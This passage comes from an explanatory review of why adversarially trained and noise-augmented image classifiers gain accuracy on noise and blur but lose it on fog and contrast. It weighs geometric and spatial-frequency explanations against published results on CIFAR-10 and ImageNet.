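| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 61.9 | 44.2 | 30.6 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 99.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial training | 99.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| **Share of all test images (%)** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 91.2 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.0 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 92.6 | 86.1 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
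| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 76.7 |

Adversarial training beats ordinary training by a wide margin in all but the weakest noise, where its lower clean accuracy outweighs its gain in robustness. Its lead over Gaussian augmentation is less clear, since it wins at every noise level in the upper half but only at the two strongest levels as a share of all images. Zhang and colleagues also report that models trained on random noise deteriorate quickly once the noise exceeds the range used in training, so stronger training noise might have changed the ranking. In Ford and colleagues' own results, Gaussian augmentation did better on noise.

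*Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022) reports the same effect in another task, outlining objects in images, where adversarial training made a model significantly more robust to random perturbations.

Ford and colleagues could test adversarial training only on the smaller datasets, because nobody had released an ImageNet model with substantial robustness to attacks. Laugros and colleagues found gains on Gaussian noise on part of ImageNet, which fits the prediction. Rusak and colleagues then tested an adversarially trained model on the full ImageNet. It did much worse on some corruptions and slightly worse on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, where an earlier study of 100 ImageNet classes had found gains. Rusak and colleagues concluded that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to common corruptions. This contradicts the broad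 claim in Ford and colleagues' abstract that the two should improve together for "more general and realistic image corruptions", but it doesn't contradict the geometric argument, which covers only noise.

Tests of failed defences also support the argument. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that had made gradients useless to attackers without moving the decision boundary farther from the images. If the argument is right, these defences should not have improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, and they did not.

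### Why noise training gives weak protection in return

Ford and colleagues expected robustness to random noise to carry over to small attacks as well, and they found that Gaussian augmentation moderately improved robustness to such attacks. But it does very little against attacks at the standard budget. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on uniform random noise had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one trained against PGD had 46.3%.

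In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. Attacks succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer in only 2.6% of cases. Adding noise during training barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and lowered their accuracy considerably.

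These results follow from the same flat geometry, even though they seem to challenge the link between noise and attacks. Suppose the nearest error is 0.5 away. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a flat boundary gives an error rate of about one in 3.5 million. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over the data, so each image appeared with about 200 different draws of noise, almost certainly too few to include such an error. An adversary searches for it directly. The distance of 0.5 is also modest, since an attacker who may change every pixel value by 8/255 can move the image by up to 1.74.

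Networks trained on noise still make errors in noise. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. By the flat-boundary formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31. Average accuracy in noise can be high while errors this close remain. Even removing every ordinary error might not eliminate adversarial examples, since *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes problems where they exist for classifiers with no ordinary test error.

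### Why the argument stops at noise

The carry-over depends on noise spreading its length over thousands of unrelated directions, so that hardly any of it points towards the boundary. Fog, blur and loss of contrast change neighbouring pixels together. The flat-boundary calculation can be extended to Gaussian noise with correlated pixels. If $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the error rate becomes

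$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right).$$

For independent noise, the denominator is $\sigma$ for every direction $w$, so a larger $d$ always lowers the error rate. For correlated noise, the denominator depends on $w$, so training that increases $d$ can still raise the error rate if it also turns the boundary so that the corruption pushes images more directly towards it. Fog and contrast loss are not Gaussian noise, but for them too, whether adversarial training helps depends on the distance to the boundary and on which patterns of change the trained network has become more sensitive to. Adversarially trained networks do worse than ordinary ones on both of these corruptions.

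## The frequency explanation for gains on noise and losses on fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues grouped image changes by spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across an image. They proposed that adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation make a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on coarse structure. The network should then do better on corruptions that mostly disturb fine detail, such as noise, and worse on those that mostly disturb coarse structure, such as fog and loss of contrast.

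### Images as sums of waves

Adding together enough striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths will reproduce any image. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the sum needs. If $x(m,n)$ is the brightness at row $m$ and column $n$ of an image with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, the transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

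The pair $(u,v)$ labels a wave with $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right. Its coefficient $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose size (amplitude) gives the strength of the wave and whose angle (phase) gives the position of the light and dark stripes. The coefficient at $(0,0)$ gives the overall brightness. The wave at $(1,0)$ has one light and one dark band, each covering half the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the highest-frequency wave has 16 cycles in each direction and looks like a checkerboard of single pixels.

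Low frequencies carry the layout and broad shapes of a scene, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. The squared amplitudes of all the frequencies add up to the squared length of the image, up to a constant factor. Researchers can therefore measure what share of an image's or a corruption's energy lies in any frequency band.

### Where images and corruptions have their energy

Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Yin and colleagues measured the spectrum of each corruption by subtracting clean CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions, taking the Fourier transform of the differences and averaging the amplitudes. They call a corruption high-frequency or low-frequency by comparison with natural images. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has equal energy at every frequency, but it counts as high-frequency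 because natural images have little energy in fine detail.

Blur weakens high frequencies and leaves low ones almost intact, so the change it makes is also relatively high in frequency. Loss of contrast moves every pixel towards the image's mean brightness. If contrast falls to a fraction $c$, the change is $(c-1)$ times the image with its mean removed. Its spectrum therefore has the same shape as the image's, apart from the coefficient for overall brightness, and lies mostly in the low frequencies. Fog adds a haze that varies slowly across the image, so its energy is mostly low-frequency too.

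*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) scores 19 CIFAR-10 corruptions by how strongly low frequencies dominate them. Fog, colour saturation, contrast and brightness score highest, at 12.0 to 12.9. The four kinds of noise score lowest, at 3.6 to 3.8, and the blurs fall in between, at 7.0 to 10.6. Recent papers group corruptions in much the same way. *FastDINOv2* (2025) counts brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses fog as its low-frequency example and Gaussian blur as its high-frequency one, and treats elastic distortion as a mixture.

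### Accuracy by corruption, with and without filters

Yin and colleagues compared ordinary, Gaussian-augmented and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with two others that received only filtered images. One network's low-pass filter kept only the central 15-by-15 block of the 32-by-32 frequency grid, which holds the lowest frequencies. The other network's high-pass filter removed the lowest frequencies. Neither network was trained on noise or adversarial examples.

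| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 36 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 65 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 62 |
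| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 | 84 | 64 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 93 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 |

As in Ford and colleagues' results, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both helped with noise and glass blur and hurt on fog. On contrast, Gaussian augmentation lost 25 points, while adversarial training lost only 5 on average over five severities. At the highest severity, Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

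The low-pass filter produced a similar pattern with no adversary and no added noise. It raised accuracy by 31 points on glass blur and lowered it by 8 on fog and 13 on contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by only 2 points on fog and 4 on contrast, compared with 14 on shot noise and 18 on impulse noise. So on CIFAR-10, relying on coarse structure is enough to make a network less accurate on fog and contrast.

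The frequency explanation doesn't fully account for the gains on noise. The low-pass filter gave a gain of 7 points on shot noise, less than half the gain from adversarial training. This filter lets through $15^2/32^2$, or 22%, of the energy of noise that is independent across pixels, and the network that classified the filtered images had never trained on disturbed images. Adversarial training probably also makes a network more stable at the frequencies it continues to use.

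### Sensitivity to one frequency at a time

The corruptions in the benchmark mix many frequencies, so Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on single waves. They perturbed each image as

$$\tilde{x}=x+r\,a\,U_{u,v},$$

where $U_{u,v}$ is a wave of frequency $(u,v)$ scaled to length 1, $a$ is the length of the perturbation, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, chosen separately for each colour channel. They measured the error rate on 1,000 test images at every frequency and plotted the results as a coloured grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre. They called this plot a Fourier heat map.

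The heat map for CIFAR-10 uses $a = 4$. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of one colour channel, this changes each pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range, roughly four times the usual training budget of 8/255. The map therefore shows how networks respond to changes closer in size to a corruption than to a standard attack.

The ordinary network had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies. Both also shrank the patch of low error at the centre of the map, which Yin and colleagues describe as a subtle but distinct loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies.

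Noise limited to a band of frequencies showed the loss more clearly. Gaussian noise was filtered to keep only the chosen band, then rescaled to a length of 8 in each colour channel so that its total strength was the same for every band. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise was only in the central 3-by-3 block of frequencies, but the other two did far better when it was only in the high frequencies. The central block contains just 9 of the 1,024 frequencies, but an advantage there can still matter a great deal in fog, because fog's energy is concentrated around them.

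### Accuracy change and the share of high-frequency energy

To compare all the corruptions on one scale, Yin and colleagues calculated the high-frequency share of each:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(x)-x\rVert^2},$$

where $C(x)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ is a high-pass filter that keeps a 27-by-27 block of frequencies. For independent noise, the share is $27^2/32^2$, or 71%. They then plotted each network's gain or loss in accuracy, relative to the ordinary network, against this share. For adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter, the gain tended to rise with the high-frequency share. For the high-pass filter, the loss tended to grow.

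This plot supports the explanation, but many of its 15 points are not independent tests, since three of the corruptions are kinds of noise and five are kinds of blur. The measure is also rough, because the filter keeps a wave only if it varies fairly quickly in both directions, so fine vertical stripes count as low-frequency. And the relation doesn't hold for every kind of training, since training on noise with the same spectrum as fog lowered accuracy on fog.

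Chan and colleagues found the same tendency with a different network and their own measure of frequency. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered accuracy from 86% to 56% on fog and from 75% to 41% on contrast. It raised accuracy from 49% to 75% on Gaussian noise and from 50% to 73% on glass blur. The losses on fog and contrast were each more than twice the 14-point loss on clean images. Across all 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between a corruption's frequency and the gain from adversarial training, calculated from their results, is about 0.85.

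Chan and colleagues also tried to change the frequency balance directly by adding a term to the training loss of networks trained against a simple one-step attack. The term pushed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels towards either low or high frequencies.

| Accuracy (%) | Pushed towards high frequencies | No push | Pushed towards low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 67 | 63 | 57 |
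| Contrast | 51 | 44 | 42 |
| Gaussian noise | 63 | 69 | 77 |
| Impulse noise | 58 | 65 | 72 |

The order matches the explanation's prediction for all four corruptions. But the push towards low frequencies also raised accuracy under a PGD attack from almost zero to 46%, so it changed more than the frequency balance. Comparing the first two columns avoids that problem, because neither of those networks resists PGD, but the differences are small relative to the variation between training runs.

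### Why training would favour coarse structure

Nothing in ordinary training pushes a classifier to discard low- or high-frequency information. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered images and found that both bands were useful. Accuracy exceeded 30% on low-pass images that showed only blobs of colour, and reached 50% on high-pass images whose content people could hardly see.

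Natural images have so little energy at high frequencies that an adversary with the usual perturbation budget can erase a fine pattern or replace it with one typical of another class. Coarse patterns are much stronger, so the same budget changes them proportionally less. A network trained to classify the altered images correctly should therefore learn to depend more on coarse patterns.

The formula for correlated noise illustrates how this could help with noise and hurt with fog. Besides the distance $d$ to the boundary, the error rate depends on $w^\top\Sigma w$, the variance of the noise in the direction $w$ perpendicular to the boundary. If the noise has the same statistics everywhere in the image, then

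$$w^\top\Sigma w=\sum_{u,v}|\hat w(u,v)|^2\,S(u,v),$$

where $\hat w$ is the Fourier transform of $w$, scaled so that its squared amplitudes sum to 1, and $S(u,v)$ is the variance of the noise at each frequency. The sum measures how far the frequencies the network is sensitive to overlap with those the noise disturbs. For independent noise, the sum is the same whatever the network depends on, but for noise concentrated at low frequencies, it grows as $w$ shifts towards them. If its square root grows by a larger factor than $d$, the error rate rises.

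Tests on filtered images support the claim that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks depend on coarse structure. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, kept only the central 16-by-16 block of frequencies in the test images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 46.7%, and the adversarially trained network's from 82.0% to 78.6%. With a 20-by-20 block, both scored about 81%. The finer detail outside that block added 14 points to the ordinary network's accuracy but only 1 point to the adversarially trained network's, which may explain much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training.

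Gaussian augmentation fits this account less well. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on images that kept only the frequencies within a radius of 5 from the centre of the spectrum. Accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary training, 19.5% with Gaussian augmentation and 67.5% with adversarial training. When the radius was 11, which removes less detail, the Gaussian-augmented network reached 84.4% and the ordinary one 78.1%. Gaussian augmentation therefore seems to reduce dependence on only the finest detail. Yet in Yin and colleagues' results, it lost as much as adversarial training on fog and far more on contrast, so dependence on coarse structure alone does not explain the size of those losses.

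### The frequency content of attacks

Yin and colleagues tested the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise and found that their frequencies depend on the network being attacked. They ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. Perturbations against the ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which made them high-frequency relative to natural images. Those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much as natural images are.

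The shift occurs because PGD follows the gradient, which is largest at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. Krishnamachari and colleagues calculated how each network's gradient was distributed across frequencies and found that the attacks had a closely matching distribution. When they trained networks to be sensitive mainly to the middle frequencies, the attacks shifted to those frequencies.

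In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) swapped frequency bands between clean and attacked images to find which parts of a perturbation are harmful. The middle and high frequencies did most of the harm to an ordinary convolutional network, while the low and middle frequencies did most of the harm to an adversarially trained one. In separate tests with filtered images, low and middle frequencies were also the harmful ones for ordinarily trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

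The frequencies that attacks use before adversarial training also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training moved the perturbations from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it, attacks on ordinary networks already used low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The difference between datasets remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images and when they changed the network. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue from theory and experiments that convolutional networks' sensitivity to different frequencies follows from the distribution of energy across frequencies in the training images, which could explain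 the difference.

### Why removing high frequencies is no defence

JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, has had no lasting success as a defence. Several researchers proposed it on the reasoning that attacks on an ordinary network contain more fine detail than natural images do. Yin and colleagues use the heat map to explain the failure. The ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency, so an attacker who can no longer use the high ones will find errors at lower ones.

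Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering. In their tests on ordinary convolutional networks, low-pass filtering raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to about 40%. But they computed those attacks against the network without the filter, and an attacker who knows about the filter can account for it. Huang and colleagues tested something closer to that case by training a network only on low-pass images and then attacking it. Its accuracy was 92.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.05% under PGD, compared with 51.7% under PGD for the adversarially trained network.

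Other ways of making a network depend on coarse structure have also given limited protection. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues replaced some of the training images with versions that preserved structure only at low frequencies. This greatly changed how much the networks depended on different frequencies but only modestly improved their resistance to attack. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), Huang, Chen and Lin built a classifier on features from an image-generating model. It was less sensitive to high frequencies and more resistant to small attacks than an ordinary classifier, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. Current models that combine images and text are also vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different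 Representations* (2026), attacks restricted to either band had a success rate of at least 79%.

Adversarial training therefore shifts a network towards coarse structure and also trains it to give the right answer when an adversary disturbs that structure. However, this training only covers disturbances within a perturbation budget that fog far exceeds.

### The missing ImageNet comparison

Yin and colleagues' evidence about adversarial training comes entirely from CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet results cover ordinary training, Gaussian augmentation, the two filters and AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that improved accuracy on most corruptions. Gaussian augmentation had much the same effect as on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% and lowering it on fog from 57% to 47% and on contrast from 44% to 36%. They did not test whether adversarial training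 would do the same on ImageNet.

Krishnamachari and colleagues partly filled this gap with networks trained on 25 ImageNet classes. They tested these networks on every corruption type except noise, at severity 2 of 5. Their adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 3. They also trained a network without adversarial training, using a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Low-frequency penalty method |
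|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 13.7 | 46.7 |
| Contrast | 40.9 | 18.5 | 46.6 |
| Defocus blur | 59.2 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Glass blur | 68.8 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| JPEG compression | 74.1 | 79.0 | 75.5 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast, compared with 3 on clean images, and it did not improve accuracy on blur. The network trained with the penalty improved on blur, as the frequency explanation predicts, but it did not lose accuracy on fog or contrast. On these images, making a network depend on low frequencies was not enough to cause the losses seen with adversarial training.

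## Where the frequency explanation falls short

A corruption's frequencies alone don't determine how it affects a network. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise that had the frequencies of fog, it got much worse at classifying foggy images.

They measured how strongly fog disturbs each frequency on average, and then drew random noise to match:

$$\delta=\sum_{u,v} z_{u,v}\,U_{u,v},\qquad z_{u,v}\sim N(0,\sigma_{u,v}^2).$$

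Here $U_{u,v}$ is the same unit-length wave as in the heat map, and $\sigma_{u,v}$ is set so that the noise is typically as strong as fog at that frequency.

| Accuracy on fog (%), by severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog-matched noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The heat map showed that training on fog-matched noise made the network more tolerant of low-frequency waves, as intended, but the network still lost 28 points on the thickest fog. This weakens part of the case for the frequency explanation. Adversarially trained networks lose both some tolerance of the lowest-frequency waves and some accuracy on fog, but the first loss may not cause the second.

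Maiya and colleagues describe Yin and colleagues' experiment as showing that training on low-frequency perturbations does not help against low frequencies, and they report the opposite from their own tests. They restricted the training adversary to one frequency band at a time and found that each network resisted attacks in the band it had trained on. The two results are compatible because Yin and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy on fog, whereas Maiya and colleagues measured resistance to attacks.

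### What a spectrum leaves out

The spectra that Yin and colleagues matched give the average strength of each wave but not its phase, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall. The spectra therefore don't show whether the disturbance lines up with anything in the image.

Disturbances with the same spectrum can affect an image very differently, as loss of contrast shows. Reducing contrast to a fraction $c$ of its original value adds $(c-1)$ times the image with its mean removed, so the change is perfectly negatively correlated with the image. Shapes become fainter but stay in place, and scaling the contrast by $1/c$ restores the original apart from rounding. Random noise with the same spectrum as this change is uncorrelated with the image on average. It adds light and dark blobs the same sizes as the objects, and no filter can remove them because the noise and the image have their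 energy at the same frequencies in the same proportions. With $c=0.4$, the noise would have 36% of the image's energy at every frequency. A network could learn to cope with one disturbance without learning anything useful about the other.

Fog both adds a smooth haze and reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it. One plausible reason that training on fog-matched noise fails is that it teaches the network to rely less on faint, large-scale shapes, which are most of what remains visible in thick fog.

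Yin and colleagues offer a different hypothesis. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy but can't ignore coarse structure. In their filtering tests, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

Maiya and colleagues found a similar asymmetry by deleting frequencies at random during training and then testing on normal images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. This asymmetry would explain why no low-frequency counterpart to Gaussian augmentation works as well, but it is less clear why the asymmetry should make accuracy on fog fall so far.

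### Gains at both ends of the spectrum

AutoAugment improves accuracy on noise, fog and contrast together, although the frequency explanation can suggest that a network must lose accuracy on fog and contrast to become robust to noise. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because those corruptions are in the test. On CIFAR-10-C, it still raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on impulse noise, from 57% to 76% on glass blur, from 82% to 95% on contrast and from 90% to 95% on fog. Of the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelation, from 73% to 71%. The mCE was 64, against 100 for ordinary training and 108 for adversarial training, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

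AutoAugment is less robust to noise than the methods that specialize in it. It reached 78% on shot noise, compared with 92% for Gaussian augmentation, and its heat map shows that it is less robust than the ordinary network at some frequencies. But its results show that losses on fog and contrast come from particular training methods, not from robustness to noise itself.

Training on a wide range of corruptions gave a similar result. For each of 13 corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained a network on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on every corruption except brightness, where it fell by about 1 point, but it rose by less than 1 point on fog. It rose far more on the noises and blurs, partly because the training set still contained similar corruptions.

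Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, accepted that a single network may face a tradeoff and combined two networks. They fine-tuned one on Gaussian noise and blur, and penalized the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values in its first layer's outputs, which discourages abrupt changes. This made it specialize in high frequencies. They fine-tuned the other on contrast changes, to specialize in low frequencies, and averaged the two networks' predictions. All the networks in the table below also trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment, which distorts images with randomly altered image-processing networks.

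| ImageNet results (lower is better) | One network | Two similar networks | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 24.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| mCE | 53.6 | 51.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 46 | 43 | 36 |
| Contrast | 48 | 46 | 35 |
| Fog | 54 | 53 | 53 |
| Motion blur | 50 | 49 | 56 |
| Zoom blur | 61 | 61 | 66 |

The rows for single corruptions give error as a percentage of AlexNet's. The specialists did better on noise and contrast, but those gains are less impressive because the specialists were trained on those corruptions. Frequency does not separate the blurs on which they improved from those on which they got worse. They did better on defocus blur and glass blur but worse on motion blur and zoom blur, which Saikia and colleagues class as high-frequency.

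Another problem is that most of the improvement probably came from the extra training images, not from dividing the spectrum between two networks. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, a pair of AugMix networks had an average corruption error of 39.1%. Fine-tuning both on noise, blur and contrast lowered it to 29.0%. Fine-tuning one on noise and blur and the other on contrast instead lowered it to 28.4%, and adding the first-layer penalty brought it to 25.9%.

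Low-frequency training did better in the same tests than in the fog-noise experiment. Fine-tuning on contrast changes improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without raising clean error. This fits the account above, since changing the contrast preserves the shapes in the image, as fog does to some degree, and fog-matched noise does not. The high-frequency specialist improved on noise and blur and got worse on clean images and low-frequency corruptions, as the frequency explanation predicts.

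### Changing the frequencies a network uses

A correlation between a corruption's frequency and the effect of training can't establish that frequency is the cause, because fog and noise differ in many other ways. Chan and colleagues provided stronger evidence by directly changing a network's frequency balance and measuring the effect on its accuracy.

The term they added to the training loss scores how the gradient with respect to the pixels is spread over frequencies. Let $M_1,\dots,M_l$ be the strengths of the frequencies in one row of the gradient's spectrum, from lowest to highest. The row's score is

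$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

with exponents that fall evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. Because the exponents sum to zero, doubling the whole gradient leaves the score unchanged, so it measures the balance of frequencies and not the overall sensitivity. Chan and colleagues added up the scores of all rows and columns and trained the network to make the total larger, which pushes it towards low frequencies, or smaller, which pushes it towards high ones.

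They ran the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes), TinyImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but tested common corruptions only on the two CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR-10 results with one-step adversarial training fit the explanation, but the push towards low frequencies also made those networks resistant to attacks. Adding the push to ordinary training separates the two effects, because those networks stayed defenceless against PGD attacks.

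| Change in accuracy from the low-frequency push, in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Fog | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| Contrast | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Frost | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| Glass blur | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| Gaussian noise | +5.6 | +0.9 |
| Impulse noise | +2.3 | −2.3 |

The CIFAR-10 results roughly fit the explanation, with large gains in robustness to noise and a small loss for contrast. The CIFAR-100 results show nearly the opposite pattern. Robustness improved more for frost and fog than for any kind of noise, and it fell for impulse noise. The two CIFAR-100 networks were also trained with different learning rates, which may account for some of the general improvement but does not obviously explain why robustness to low-frequency corruptions improved most.

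The push towards high frequencies didn't have the predicted effect on CIFAR-100 either. When added to one-step adversarial training, it barely changed accuracy on fog and raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 28% to 32%, although the explanation predicts a fall on noise. The rise is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence against the explanation, but the CIFAR-10 result did not replicate on CIFAR-100. Chan and colleagues' intervention supports frequency balance as one cause of the pattern on CIFAR-10, but not as a general law.

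Other ways of shifting the balance between low and high frequencies have also given results that frequency alone would not predict. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that an L2 penalty, which keeps a network's weights small, strongly suppressed its use of high frequencies. The network then handled low-resolution images better, as expected, but its accuracy fell faster than the ordinary network's as Gaussian noise increased. The paper suggests this happened because the network had lost redundant features that could have helped when noise also disturbed the coarse structure.

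Shao and colleagues found that a large push towards low frequencies made networks only modestly more resistant to attack. Networks trained with guidance from brain data shifted only slightly towards low frequencies but became noticeably more robust. Training on filtered images gave no advantage.

### Differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the evidence for the frequency explanation comes from CIFAR-10, where adversarial training moves a network's weak points from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues tested whether the same happens on ImageNet and TinyImageNet by attacking networks at one frequency at a time. On both datasets, adversarial training kept the overall pattern of strong and weak frequencies and improved resistance across the spectrum. A move from high to low frequencies therefore can't be the whole reason ImageNet networks lose accuracy on fog, since they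 already depended mainly on low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training did increase that dependence, so a weaker version of the explanation remains possible.

The best frequencies to train against also differed between datasets. Maiya and colleagues varied how the training adversary divided its changes between low and high frequencies. On the two larger datasets, shifting the changes towards low frequencies generally increased resistance to attack and reduced clean accuracy, although on ImageNet resistance dropped sharply near the low-frequency extreme. On CIFAR-10, the same shift increased resistance at first, but resistance then fell steeply. They did not test the networks on common corruptions.

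Saikia and colleagues list corruption scores for a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on the full ImageNet. Its error was 118% of AlexNet's on fog and 111% on contrast, compared with 66% and 71% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It was also worse on Gaussian noise, at 91% against 80%, and better only on glass blur and pixelation. Its error on clean images was 46.2%, nearly double the ordinary network's 23.9%, which probably cancelled any benefit on noise. The frequency explanation fits the broad ordering here, since performance suffered most on low-frequency corruptions, but it would not reliably predict whether the network gains or loses on a given corruption.

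### Features that corruptions disturb

A network's features are the quantities it computes from an image, and recent work has looked at which of them change when the image does. For a feature $z$, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured

$$D=\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert},$$

the change in the feature divided by the change that corruption $h$ makes to the image. They called a feature robust if $D$ was below a chosen threshold. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the share of robust features shrank from the early layers to the late ones. It shrank for Gaussian noise and fog alike, and the other 13 corruptions showed the same trend, so instability in the deeper layers is not peculiar to either end of the spectrum.

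To test whether stable features matter, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels in the network's first stage by stability, switched off half of them and retrained a final classifier on clean images. Keeping the stable half gave a smaller drop from clean to corrupted accuracy on all 15 corruptions. The drop can also shrink because clean accuracy has fallen, so this measure may overstate the benefit. Because they ranked the channels separately for each corruption, the result also does not show that channels stable in noise are stable in fog.

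Their training method keeps the more stable half of the first-stage filters and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the ones it kept. Measured as a percentage of AlexNet's error, the error of a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe fell from 67.5% to 57.0% on Gaussian noise but rose from 48.8% to 52.5% on fog, the usual tradeoff. The same method produced no such tradeoff in ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, where error fell from 50.0% to 44.8% on noise and from 50.8% to 44.3% on fog.

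Yang and colleagues did not test attacks. Research on attacks often refers to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can destroy. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm from these features in unaltered photographs. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 2,140 that an adversarially trained one got right, and the reverse happened for 5,002. When high frequencies were removed from the 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

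Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the high frequencies of these images onto other photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The original wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of random pairs. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of the image, and an average spectrum discards that alignment.

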